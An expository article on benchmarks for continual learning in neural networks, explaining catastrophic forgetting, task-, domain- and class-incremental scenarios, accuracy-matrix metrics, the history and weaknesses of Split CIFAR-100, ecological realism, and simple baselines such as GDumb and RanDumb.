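# Benchmarks for continual learning: split image classification and ecologically realistic tasks

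## What continual learning is and how it is scored

Continual learning is learning from data or experience that arrives in sequence, while keeping useful earlier knowledge. People do this easily. A pianist who takes up the violin, for example, can still play the piano. Artificial neural networks are poor at it. Developers usually train a network and freeze it before putting it to use. When a lot of new data arrives later, the most common response, as Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), is to discard the network and train a new one from scratch on all the data collected so far. For a large language model, that may cost millions of dollars each time.

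Researchers study the problem by giving a network a stream, which is an ordered sequence of data or experience. Most of them divide the stream into tasks. A task is any segment that the test's designer treats as one unit, and it can be almost any size. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* that the literature uses "task" both for telling two handwritten digits apart and for a whole dataset of instructions for a language model.

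### Why networks forget

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In training, a program feeds the network some examples, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This procedure takes no account of earlier examples. So if a network has learned to tell 0s from 1s and then trains only on 2s and 3s, training changes the same weights to fit the 2s and 3s and overwrites the settings that worked for the 0s and 1s.

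Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen found drastic losses after even a little training on new material, far worse than anything seen in people, and called the effect catastrophic. Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that the damage would be mild because the many small changes from new training would mostly cancel out, according to the history in van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*. The same network can learn both the old and new tasks if their examples are mixed together, so the forgetting isn't caused by a lack of capacity. Joint training, which means training on all the data at once, is therefore the usual reference for what a continual learner could reach.

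Measures that protect a network's old knowledge tend to interfere with new learning. In the extreme case, a network that never changed would forget nothing but couldn't learn. Researchers call this trade-off the stability-plasticity dilemma, where plasticity is the ability to keep learning.

A network can also lose plasticity when nothing is done to protect old knowledge, and a test that measures only forgetting would miss this. Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of photograph apart (cats from houses, then stop signs from school buses, and so on). They tested each network only on the pair it had just learned, so forgetting could not affect the result. The networks got up to 88% right on early pairs, but by the 2,000th pair they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse. Re-randomising a tiny share of little-used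 units at every step prevented the decline.

*A continual learning survey* (2019) sorts methods for reducing forgetting into three families. Replay mixes stored or generated earlier examples into the new training data. Regularization adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered for earlier tasks. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced one such method, elastic weight consolidation, in which the penalty for each weight is proportional to the square of the distance it has moved, multiplied by an estimate of how much earlier tasks depend on it. Parameter isolation gives each task its own weights, which prevents interference but requires a way to know which set to use.

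These families developed under assumptions that *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) spells out: learning happens in a training stage before deployment, the weights hold what the network has learned, and they change through gradient updates (the nudges described above) on data that someone has supplied or collected beforehand. None of these assumptions is essential. A language model can learn without changing its weights by keeping earlier experience in its input (in-context learning) or by drawing on a memory or a library of skills stored outside the model.

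### Three scenarios

A stream's difficulty depends heavily on what information the learner gets at test time. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) separated three cases, and *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) gave them fuller definitions and everyday examples.

- In a task-incremental test the learner knows which task each example belongs to. Playing several musical instruments is like this, because a player always knows which one she is holding.
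- In a domain-incremental test the possible answers stay the same while the kind of input changes, and nobody tells the learner which kind it has. A driver who learns in sunshine and later in snow still has the same things to do with the wheel and pedals.
- In a class-incremental test the learner must choose among all classes seen so far, without knowing the task. After lessons on cats and dogs, and later on cows and horses, it has to tell a cat from a cow, although the two never appeared in the same lesson.

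The same stream can serve for all three. Split MNIST, a popular toy problem, divides a collection of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. If the pairs run 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on, the task-incremental question about an image from the first pair is whether it is a 0 or a 1. The domain-incremental question is whether the digit is even or odd, and the class-incremental one is which of the ten digits it is. van de Ven and colleagues ran a range of methods on all three versions. Four rows of their results, as percentages correct after the last task, are enough to give the pattern:

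| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, one task after another | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| Replay, 100 stored images per digit | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

A network that recognised only the final two of the ten digits would score about 20% in the last column. Elastic weight consolidation scores hardly better than that, though its score in the first column is excellent. According to the 2022 paper, this is probably because a penalty can at best preserve the boundary between 0 and 1 while the network learns the one between 2 and 3. Replay also lets the network compare a 1 with a 2, which the penalty does not.

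High scores in the first column are easier to reach than they look, because a learner that always knows the task can keep a small separate network for each one and forget nothing. This approach scored 99.6% on Split MNIST, and only two of the nine other methods beat it, by a few hundredths of a percentage point. A high task-incremental score is therefore weak evidence of progress unless the method is also more accurate than separate networks or uses fewer resources. Split CIFAR-100, the standard test with photographs, can be set up in the same three ways.

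### The accuracy matrix

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed a way of keeping score that remains in wide use. After the learner finishes each task, the experimenter tests it on every task, including those still to come. The results fill a square table R, in which R(i,j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. With T tasks, and with b(j) standing for the accuracy on task j of a network with random weights before any training, three summary scores follow:

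- Average accuracy is the mean of the last row: [R(T,1) + R(T,2) + … + R(T,T)] / T.
- Backward transfer is the mean of R(T,j) − R(j,j) over every task except the last. It compares accuracy at the end of the stream with accuracy just after learning the task, so forgetting makes it negative.
- Forward transfer is the mean of R(j−1,j) − b(j) over every task except the first. It compares accuracy on a task just before training on it with the accuracy of the untrained network.

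Take three tasks, each a choice among ten answers, so that chance is 10%:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| After training on task 2 | 70 | 90 | 10 |
| After training on task 3 | 50 | 70 | 90 |

Average accuracy is (50 + 70 + 90) / 3 = 70. Accuracy fell from 90 to 50 on task 1 and from 90 to 70 on task 2, so backward transfer is (−40 − 20) / 2 = −30. Accuracy on tasks 2 and 3 was at chance, 10, just before the model trained on each, so forward transfer is 0.

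Matrices from real experiments can look much the same. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained an ordinary network on twenty versions of the digit collection, each with its pixels scrambled in a different fixed way. Accuracy on the first version fell from 78% right after training on it to 45% after nineteen versions. After the full stream, the network had an average accuracy of 60%, backward transfer of −20 points and forward transfer of about 1 point.

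The average alone can mislead. A second learner that scored only 70 on each task but forgot nothing would also average 70, with backward transfer of 0. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato would prefer that learner, since they favour the model with better transfer when two averages are similar. But someone who mostly needs the newest task would prefer the first learner, which scores 90 on it.

Forward transfer is the help that earlier learning gives to later learning, and much of that help could be in learning the next task faster or better. This formula, however, measures only success on a task before any training on it. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato expected little such success when the learner gets only a number to identify each task. The 0 in the worked example therefore doesn't show whether the first two tasks made the third one easier to learn.

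Backward transfer also doesn't show whether a network that scores badly on an old task could recover it after a handful of examples. *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) criticizes the standard scores for ignoring this. In practice, losing a skill is a much smaller problem if it comes back in minutes than if it needs full retraining. Hou and colleagues cite work on language models in which part of the apparent forgetting could be reversed with a few examples.

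A deeper difficulty is that the rows and columns of the matrix are tasks whose boundaries someone had to choose. Korte and colleagues tested how much this choice matters with a small network that learned to imitate a second network, whose weights drifted along a fixed path. They kept the path and the total amount of training data the same and cut the stream into 5, 10 or 50 tasks. With finer tasks, the learner retained less from stretches unlike the final one and more from stretches that resembled it. Running the tasks in reverse order reversed this pattern. They also argue that a learner's forgetting score can change with the boundaries even when the learner makes no use of them and its answers stay exactly the same, because the score compares segments that the experimenter chose.

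Learning can also be assessed without a matrix. For *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, domain experts checked whether performance on each proposed task would measurably improve over time. One simple measure of such improvement is gain, which is a system's score with access to its earlier experience minus its score on the same problems without that experience.

### What a test should resemble

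Whether any of these scores predicts performance in use depends on how closely the test resembles that use. Psychologists have long argued over the same problem under the name of ecological validity. Egon Brunswik, who coined the term, used it specifically for the correlation between a cue available to an observer and the fact that the observer wants to know. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience*, a commentary on research methods, uses the example of guessing a person's age. Grey hair would have high ecological validity if it correlated closely with age.

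The modern use of the term is closer to another of Brunswik's ideas, representative design. Experimenters carefully sample their subjects so that they can generalise to a population, but they pick the stimuli and tasks by hand. *Keep it real*, an article on method in cognitive neuroscience, recounts that Brunswik thought this was a double standard. He wanted researchers to sample situations the way they sample people, by first stating the conditions to which their results should apply and then drawing test situations that keep the frequencies and correlations found in those conditions.

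Later researchers often skipped the first step. In *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) object that psychologists now call experiments ecologically valid or invalid without giving any criteria. They find the same dispute at the end of the nineteenth century, when Mills objected that cats shut in Thorndike's puzzle boxes could not act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had found no concrete fault with the boxes and "simply names them unnatural". Hammond later argued that there is no "real world" to generalise to, because nobody has specified its properties. Holleman and colleagues agree, and think researchers should specify the setting and behaviour they care about, such as where people look while baking a cake together.

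The advice carries over to machines with little change. In an example from Korte and colleagues, a robot that only loads a dishwasher and a model deployed across changing domains both learn continually, but a good test for one could be a poor test for the other. Artificiality can also be useful. Much of the reliable knowledge about forgetting comes from split datasets because their designers hold so much fixed. Ecological realism is the degree to which a test resembles the conditions of intended use, and it makes more sense to judge it one property at a time. Seven properties matter most for continual learning.

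- The order of data may come from the world or from the experimenter. In split image tests a random draw commonly sets both the grouping of classes and the order of tasks, so two studies that report the same benchmark may have used different sequences.
- Recurrence is the return of earlier objects, classes or situations later in the stream. If things come back often, quick relearning may be worth more than perfect retention. If they never come back during training but still appear in the final test, everything hangs on retention.
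- Boundaries between tasks can be sharp and announced, or gradual, or absent. Some methods depend on them, because they update a memory or save a copy of the network at each switch.
- Feedback in most image tests is a correct label for every training example. Deployed agents seldom get anything so good. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) describes the usual case as a single record of what the agent did, with incomplete information about what went wrong and no way to reproduce the failure on demand.
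- The learner's own actions may or may not affect what it meets next. A fixed collection of photographs stays the same whatever the learner answers, a limit that *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) notes even for photographs in time order. A robot that walks differently gets different data, so two methods on the same interactive test can end up with different streams.
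- Limits on memory and computation create much of the difficulty. A learner that could store everything and retrain on all of it after each new example would have no need to forget. Many benchmarks restrict the number of stored examples, whereas in the continued training of large language models the tighter limit is often computing time.
- Starting knowledge ranges from random weights to a model that has already read much of the internet. Developers rarely publish the full training data of such models, so an experimenter often cannot tell whether a supposedly new task is new to the model at all.

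## Split CIFAR-100, the standard image test

Split CIFAR-100 fixes nearly all of these properties in advance, usually in the way simplest for the experimenter. For example, old classes never return, and every boundary is sharp.

The images come from CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs that takes its name from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Each photograph is only 32 pixels wide and 32 high, about the size of a desktop icon, and belongs to one of 100 classes, such as bicycles, lions or sunflowers. Every class has 500 images for training and 100 for testing. The most common version turns the collection into a stream like this:

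1. Shuffle the 100 classes and deal them into ten tasks of ten classes. Each task then has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images.
2. Train the network on the first task, going through its images as many times as the rules allow.
3. Take those training images away. Many versions let the learner keep a few of them for replay.
4. Test the network on every task so far, then repeat with the next task.

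By the end, the network has gone nine tasks without a new picture of the first ten classes, but must still recognise them. *iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016) introduced this kind of learning with the example of a child at the zoo, who learns about many new animals without forgetting the pet at home. The child sees the pet again that evening, whereas a network trained on Split CIFAR-100 gets no more pictures of earlier classes, except perhaps a few saved ones.

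### One name, many tests

Almost every step of the recipe leaves something to decide. Take the number of classes per task. *Exemplar-Free Continual Transformer with Convolutions* (2023) uses 5, 10 and 20 tasks, and another popular layout puts half the classes in a large first task and adds the rest in small groups. Rebuffi and colleagues measured how much this matters. Their method, iCaRL, stores up to 2,000 images and gives a new photograph the label of the class whose stored examples it most resembles on average. They compared it with distillation, which stores no images and instead trains the network to keep reproducing its earlier outputs. The scores are percentages correct, averaged over the tests after each task:

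| Classes per task | iCaRL | Distillation, no stored images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.0 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 61.2 | 32.6 |
| 10 | 64.1 | 44.4 |
| 20 | 67.2 | 54.4 |
| 50 | 68.6 | 64.5 |

The gap between the methods shrinks from 45 points with two classes per task to 4 points with fifty. Someone who tested only the fifty-class tasks in the last row could reasonably conclude that stored images hardly help.

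The rule for allocating memory also affects scores, even when two rules end up storing the same number of images. Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Class-incremental learning*, compared a fixed store of 2,000 images with a store that grows by 20 images per class. Both hold 20 images of each class after the tenth task, but after the second task the fixed store holds 100 per class. Ordinary training with replay scored 65.7% at that point with the fixed store and 49.9% with the growing one. By the tenth task the gap had shrunk to about 3 points (37.9% against 34.6%), so the choice of memory rule affects an average over all the steps much more than it affects the final score.

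The number of passes through the data varies widely between studies. Rebuffi and colleagues went through each task's images 70 times, and the settings that van de Ven and colleagues used amount to about 256 passes. In online continual learning, where data arrives in small batches, the learner sees each image only once. A low score there could mean that the network never finished learning a class, rather than that it forgot it.

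Class order seems to matter less, at least when it is random. Van de Ven and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times, with a new class order and new starting weights each time. Judging by their reported errors, the final score of plain replay typically varied by less than a point from run to run. But the score of A-GEM, which uses stored images only to block updates that would make the network worse on them, varied by nearly 5 points, so a single run of it could easily be misleading.

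All this makes it risky to copy a number from one paper into another's table. iCaRL scored 64.1% in the original ten-task experiment and 37.8% in van de Ven and colleagues' comparison. The first figure is an average that includes early tests with few classes to choose from, while the second is the score after the last task. The second experiment also used a network with far fewer layers and kept the lower ones frozen. Joint training reached only 49.8% there, compared with 68.6% in the first experiment. Less memory can't explain iCaRL's lower score, since the second experiment allowed 100 stored images per class and the first had room for only 20 by the end.

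The test that Dohare and colleagues call class-incremental CIFAR-100 has a similar name but poses a different problem. They added five classes at a time but kept all the earlier images available for training. This is a sensible way to look for loss of plasticity, but it provides very little information about forgetting.

### Finding the right task

The choice with the largest effect is whether the learner knows, when tested, which task an image belongs to. van de Ven and colleagues ran Split CIFAR-100 in all three scenarios, with these percentages correct after the last task:

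| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, one task after another | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| Replay, 100 stored images per class | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| Joint training | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

In the first column, elastic weight consolidation and replay are practically tied. In the last column, replay is more than four times as accurate.

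Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, explain the drop by splitting the class-incremental problem into two parts. For any image,

P(class j of task k) = P(class j, given task k) × P(task k).

The first factor is the probability of picking the right class from the ten in a known task, which is the task-incremental problem. The second is the probability of identifying the right task. Suppose a network picks the right class 90% of the time within a known task and identifies the right task 50% of the time. Its class-incremental accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%. Perfect accuracy within tasks would raise that only to 50%, while improving task identification from 50% to 60% would raise it to 54%.

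When the numbers are accuracies over many images, the 90% has to hold among the images whose task the network identified correctly. The total can be as high as 50% if the two kinds of mistake tend to fall on the same images, and as low as 40% if they never do.

Kim and colleagues use cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. The logarithm turns the product of the two probabilities into a sum of two losses. If a network assigns 0.9 to the right class within the task and 0.5 to the right task, the losses are 0.11 and 0.69, for a total of 0.80. They prove that the total is small if and only if both parts are small. This holds even for a network that doesn't predict the task separately and picks directly among 100 classes, because each class belongs to exactly one task.

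They also show that identifying which task an image belongs to is closely tied to out-of-distribution detection, which here means detecting images that don't belong to a given task. For example, a network trained to tell lions from bicycles has to detect that a sunflower is neither, although it may not have been trained on sunflowers yet. Kim and colleagues combined methods that protect each task's weights with detectors of this kind, and the combinations beat strong existing methods by a large margin.

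Because of this product, dividing a method's class-incremental score in the table by its task-incremental score gives a rough estimate of how often it identifies the right task. The estimate is rough because van de Ven and colleagues trained separate networks for the two columns. It is about 63% for joint training, 49% for replay and 11% for elastic weight consolidation, while guessing among ten tasks would give 10%. So elastic weight consolidation preserved what the network had learned within each task but left it almost unable to tell the tasks apart.

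Masana and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained from scratch. Without the task label, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 30.2% for the best method that stored no images, and from 56.7% to 13.1% for elastic weight consolidation.

It is hard to think of a use in which anyone could tell the learner which task an image belongs to. The tasks are random groups of classes, so naming the task only tells the learner that the image shows one of ten unrelated things. A musician can see which instrument she has picked up, but nothing in a picture of a lion shows that it was grouped with clocks and sunflowers. The domain-incremental version is even stranger, because the learner has to give the class's position within its group. Van de Ven and colleagues concede that split image sets are usually less intuitive or realistic in that scenario.

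### How it became the standard

Researchers first made several tasks out of one image collection using handwritten digits. In *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013) wanted two tasks with the same underlying structure but different input formats. They compared this to learning Italian after Spanish, where much of the grammar carries over but the words change. They trained a network on MNIST, the standard digit collection, then rearranged the pixels of every image in the same random way and trained it again. Ideally, the network would keep its concepts of pen strokes and digits and learn only which pixels now made up a stroke.

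The networks managed both tasks, but apparently without the kind of transfer that had inspired the test, which was later called permuted MNIST. When Goodfellow and colleagues inspected the best network, they found that its first layer, which reads the pixels, had hardly changed. The later layers seemed to have adapted to the scrambled input instead.

The same paper tried two other pairs of tasks. One used Amazon reviews of two kinds of product, and the other paired reviews with digits. The network designs ranked very differently from pair to pair, an early warning against relying on a single test. Later researchers still mostly used the scrambled digits. *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* (2018) calls permuted MNIST a mainstay of the field and lists nine papers that used it.

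*Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (2017) used permuted digits alongside split ones. In its split MNIST, the network had a separate set of outputs for each pair of digits. According to the paper, separate outputs avoid interference in the final layer when the set of labels changes. They also require the learner to know the task at test time. The paper's test on photographs began with all ten classes of CIFAR-10, a related dataset with more images per class, and then moved to five groups of ten classes from CIFAR-100. On most tasks, the protected network did as well as or better than a network trained on that task alone. This comparison is more demanding than checking whether scores on old tasks held up, because it can show whether earlier learning helped with later tasks.

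Rebuffi and colleagues had meanwhile set out the stricter version. They noted that class-incremental learning had no agreed protocol and proposed one. The classes come in a fixed random order, and the network trains on one batch of classes at a time. After each batch, it is tested on all the classes so far. Memory and computation must stay bounded or grow very slowly. Ordinary training failed under this protocol, because after the last batch the network gave every test image a label from that batch.

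Surveys and software then made the protocol easy to repeat. Masana and colleagues adopted iCaRL's formulation of the problem, compared thirteen methods and released code that gives each method the same splits in the same order. Avalanche, a widely used library for continual learning, includes datasets, measures and common methods that are ready to run, so researchers can test new ideas on Split CIFAR-100 without building a stream themselves.

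The best available count of how widely the CIFAR datasets are used comes from *Online Continual Learning* by Bidaki, Mohammadkhah and colleagues (2025). They gathered 2,061 papers from Google Scholar and four publishers' databases, kept the 170 whose text best matched the vocabulary of online continual learning, and extracted data from the 81 that passed a quality check. CIFAR datasets appear in 61 of the 81 studies, or 75%. ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and its variants appear in 47, and MNIST in 28. Most studies use several datasets, so these counts overlap.

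This count covers only the online branch of continual learning. It also combines CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so the share for Split CIFAR-100 alone must be somewhat lower. The same studies used 83 datasets, including driving scenes and readings from wearable sensors, so researchers had many alternatives. In 2022, van de Ven and colleagues said that image collections split by class dominated continual learning as a whole, but they gave no count.

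### The case for a controlled test

Defenders of split image tests make several arguments, some of which explain the tests' popularity better than they justify it. One is that the images are tiny, so a small research group can run dozens of experiments. This has scientific value when researchers use it to repeat experiments, as Rebuffi and colleagues did by running CIFAR-100 with ten class orders because of its "manageable size". But any small dataset would offer the same advantage.

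Split CIFAR-100 is also convenient because its images come with correct labels. Almost any benchmark needs such labels on its test images so that a program can mark every answer. The training images are all labeled too, which helps the learner but is not needed for marking.

Researchers usually argue that a new method needs a score on the test everyone else used so that it can be compared with other methods. This is a good reason for each researcher to use the same test, but it would keep a poor test in use as effectively as a good one. The comparisons are also weaker than they look. Van de Ven and colleagues attribute the large number of methods that claim to be the best, even on the same dataset, to small differences between protocols. Bidaki and colleagues found that only 20% of the papers they examined linked to their code.

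The test is worth using because it gives experimenters control. They know exactly when each class disappears, can train an identical network on all the data for reference, and can change one thing at a time. Comparisons of this kind showed that elastic weight consolidation works when the learner has the task label and collapses when it doesn't. Nobody could have shown this as cleanly on a stream where classes, lighting and label quality all changed together. Van de Ven and colleagues defend the setting as a convenient way to study separate difficulties in isolation, while accepting that it poorly reflects how data changes in the real world.

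van de Ven and colleagues also tested whether their conclusions hold without sharp task boundaries, by blending each pair of MNIST digits gradually into the next and bringing the first pair back at the end. In the class-incremental version, plain replay scored 93.9%. A method that penalises changes to important weights scored 42.7%, slightly worse than ordinary training at 43.1%. The broad ranking was the same as with sharp boundaries, which is encouraging, although the test still used only digits. The gradual stream also exposed a weakness that a test with sharp, announced boundaries would have missed. Several methods rely on boundaries, and the researchers left these methods out because without boundaries they would have been too slow or would probably have performed badly.

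Class-incremental split tests do not isolate forgetting completely, because accuracy on the first task falls partly as a result of the learner having more classes to choose from. For this reason, Masana and colleagues did not use the standard forgetting score as their main measure. The joint-training row in the table above gives a sense of the size of the effect. Those networks trained on everything at once, so they had no earlier tasks to forget, yet their accuracy was 29 points lower when they had to choose among 100 classes than when they knew which ten to consider.

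Nasri, Gutiérrez-Álvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Continual Learning Approach using Pre-trained Models*, criticise the set-up as "unrealistic", but they too call such experiments "indispensable" for studying catastrophic forgetting. They object that researchers have since designed methods that assume classes arrive in neat, separate groups. They propose streams in which a random draw decides what each task contains, so that classes such as dogs and cats can reappear in later tasks.

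The rule against returning classes has a practical motive. Masana and colleagues point to robots with little storage and to laws that forbid hospitals from keeping patients' data for long. These limits justify removing old images, but they don't justify assuming that no new images of the same kind will arrive. A hospital that deletes last year's scans of a common disease will receive many more this year.

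### Use in 2025 and with pre-trained models

Newer papers still build their tests this way. *Flashbacks to Harmonize Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) uses CIFAR-100 twice, once split into ten equal tasks and once with fifty classes in the first task. It also splits CIFAR-10 and two reduced versions of ImageNet. *Exploiting Task Relationships in Continual Learning via Transferability-Aware Task Embeddings* (2025) trains on CIFAR-10 followed by ten CIFAR-100 tasks. It also includes permuted MNIST, although van de Ven and colleagues wrote in 2022 that this test was rarely used any more because people found it too artificial.

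The learner has changed more. Many recent methods start from a large network already trained on a huge image collection, keep most or all of it frozen, and train a small addition, such as a set of extra inputs that steer the network towards the current task. *Reflecting on the State of Rehearsal-free Continual Learning with Pretrained Models* (2024) lists CIFAR-100 as a frequent benchmark for continual learning and also uses ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures, sketches and other renditions of 200 kinds of object. Experimenters typically split ImageNet-R into ten tasks of twenty classes, so the stream is built the same way as in Split CIFAR-100, though the pictures are harder.

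Pre-training changes what a split test measures. A network that starts from random weights has to learn what fur and wheels look like during the stream, and later tasks can destroy that knowledge. A frozen pre-trained network keeps its features throughout and mostly has to attach new labels to them. If its earlier training included lions and bicycles, even the classes may not be new. Masana and colleagues left pre-trained networks out of their survey to avoid this sort of bias.

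Their experiments with a large first task suggest that a good start can help considerably, since learning fifty classes at once resembles a small amount of pre-training. Most methods improved under that layout, most noticeably a very simple one that freezes everything except the final layer after the first task and replays stored images. They advise anyone using a pre-trained network to include this baseline, because a good score may come more from the starting network than from the continual learning method.

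## Simple methods that match specialised ones on split image tests

Masana and colleagues' advice to try a frozen network first applies more widely, because a high score on any split image test means little until someone has run a simple method on the same test. In 2018, *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* reported that plain replay and other simple baselines could do about as well as the mainstream methods of the time. Researchers have since built deliberately crude learners, a few of which have beaten specialised methods on the tests those methods were designed for.

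### Five conditions for a fair test

*Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, by Sebastian Farquhar and Yarin Gal, blames some of the good scores on the design of the tests. It proposes five conditions, illustrated with a Mars rover that must adapt to new ground and still be able to drive on the old:

- New tasks look enough like old ones for the model to confuse them. Permuted MNIST fails here. It is as if someone had rewired all the rover's sensors at random.
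- All tasks share one set of outputs, just as the rover uses the same motors everywhere.
- Nobody names the task at test time. A rover that could reliably tell rock from dust could keep a separate controller for each, and might not need continual learning.
- The learner can't freely retrain on old tasks.
- There are more than two tasks.

The class-incremental version of Split MNIST meets all five conditions. On it, the methods that penalise weight changes performed very poorly, as they did in van de Ven and colleagues' comparison, while a method that replays generated imitations of old digits was nearly perfect. All the methods succeeded when Farquhar and Gal kept the training the same but limited the possible answers at test time to the two digits in the correct task.

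Some conditions mattered less. The penalty methods still did badly when they could go through the tasks several times. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) reports that they also fail when they start with a pre-trained network whose features are sufficient for the task.

Farquhar and Gal warn that using harder images won't fix a badly designed test. Replacing the digits with pictures of clothing made the problem harder but didn't change the ranking of the methods. Class-incremental Split CIFAR-100 does meet their conditions for a fair test, but it has weaknesses that those conditions don't cover.

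### GDumb: store a few images and start again

Prabhu, Torr and Dokania (2020), in *GDumb*, described a learner that makes no attempt to preserve what a network has learned. The name stands for "greedy sampler and dumb learner", and it works like this:

1. Fix the number of images the memory may hold, say 500.
2. When a labelled image arrives, divide that number by the number of classes seen so far to get a quota. Keep the image if its class is new or below quota, and otherwise discard it.
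3. If the memory is full, make room by deleting a random image from the largest class.
4. Before each test, train a new network from scratch on the stored images alone.

After two classes the memory holds about 250 images of each, and after ten classes about 50. The network has no earlier learning to forget, but it gets no benefit from the thousands of images the sampler discarded.

On CIFAR-10 split into five tasks, with one pass through the data and 500 stored images, GDumb scored 45.8%, while the best specialised method in that comparison scored 35.5%. GDumb trained only on the stored images, which were 1% of the training set. The specialised methods could store the same number of images and trained on the rest as well. GDumb also used the same training settings on every dataset.

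On CIFAR-100, whether GDumb or iCaRL did better depended on how the classes were divided into tasks, whereas in Rebuffi and colleagues' comparison the division changed only the size of iCaRL's lead. With twenty tasks of five classes and 2,000 stored images, GDumb averaged 45.2% over the stream and iCaRL averaged 58.8%. By the end, GDumb had fallen to 24.1%, compared with 46.9% for the best specialised method. When the first task held fifty classes and the remaining classes arrived one at a time, GDumb averaged 58.4% and iCaRL 44.2%. PODNet, the newest method in that comparison, scored 58.0% in one version and 61.4% in another.

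GDumb is no longer competitive on CIFAR-100 when methods are judged by average accuracy. *Toward industrial use of continual learning* (Konaté, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested it with ten tasks and 20 stored images per class. GDumb averaged 32.7%, while DER, which adds a new network for each task, averaged 66.8%.

The same study also measured each method's accuracy on its worst class, because a factory inspection system that misses one kind of defect is a problem even if its average accuracy is high. The summary score is the average of worst-class accuracy after each task, with a penalty for wide swings. GDumb and DER were nearly tied on CIFAR-100, at 6.5% and 6.3%, but GDumb scored much higher on CIFAR-10, at 17.4% to DER's 3.0%.

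### RanDumb: features that never learn

The earlier layers of a deep network turn pixels into features, and the last layer sorts the features into classes. Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations*, asked whether continual learners gain anything from learning the features. Their method, RanDumb, replaces the learned features with ones computed by a random function fixed before any data arrives.

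A small colour photograph is a list x of 3,072 numbers. RanDumb draws D random lists of the same length, ω₁ to ω_D, from a bell-shaped distribution and never changes them. The features of the image are then

φ(x) = (1/√D) × [cos(ω₁·x), sin(ω₁·x), …, cos(ω_D·x), sin(ω_D·x)],

where ω·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The experiments used about 25,000 features. With that many, the product φ(x)·φ(y) comes close to exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they grow more different (γ sets how fast). Classes that no straight boundary could separate in the raw pixels are often easier to separate in this larger space.

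From the stream, RanDumb keeps only running averages. For each class c it updates the mean μ_c of the features, and for all classes together it updates a covariance matrix S, a table of how much each feature varies and which features vary together. It gives a new image the label of the class with the smallest distance

(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ (S + λI)⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that keeps the inversion stable. The covariance matters because some features vary a lot in ways that don't help distinguish classes. Suppose one feature typically varies by 10 and another, unrelated to it, by 1. A difference of 5 from the class mean on the first feature adds (5/10)² = 0.25 to the distance, while the same difference on the second adds (5/1)² = 25.

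An average is the same whatever order the numbers arrive in. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Randomized Representations in Online Continual Graph Learning* (2025), which applies the idea to networks of linked items, notes that this makes classifiers based on class means independent of the order of the stream. RanDumb ends up in the same state whether the classes arrive one by one or shuffled, which in effect turns a test of continual learning into an ordinary classification problem.

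Prabhu and colleagues' strictest test presents one class at a time and allows a single pass through the data. The table gives percentages correct at the end (miniImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 100 classes):

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay, 500 stored images | 84.4 | 40.6 | 12.5 | 5.7 |
| PEC, the best specialised method | 92.3 | 58.9 | 26.5 | 14.9 |
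| RanDumb, no stored images | 98.3 | 55.6 | 28.6 | 17.7 |
| Joint training, one pass | 98.3 | 74.2 | 33.0 | 25.3 |

RanDumb scored highest on every test except CIFAR-10. A method that differs from it mainly in learning its features from the stream scored 19.7% on CIFAR-100. Removing either part of RanDumb lowers its accuracy on CIFAR-100, to 12.0% without the covariance and to 19.0% with raw pixels in place of random features. Comparing raw pixels with the average image of each class, which uses neither part, still scored 10.4%, while iCaRL, with 500 stored images, scored 5.7%.

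RanDumb leads PEC by only 2.1 points on CIFAR-100, and that lead depends on λ. Prabhu and colleagues used a larger λ for the harder datasets. With the miniImageNet value, RanDumb would have scored 26.1% on CIFAR-100, slightly below PEC.

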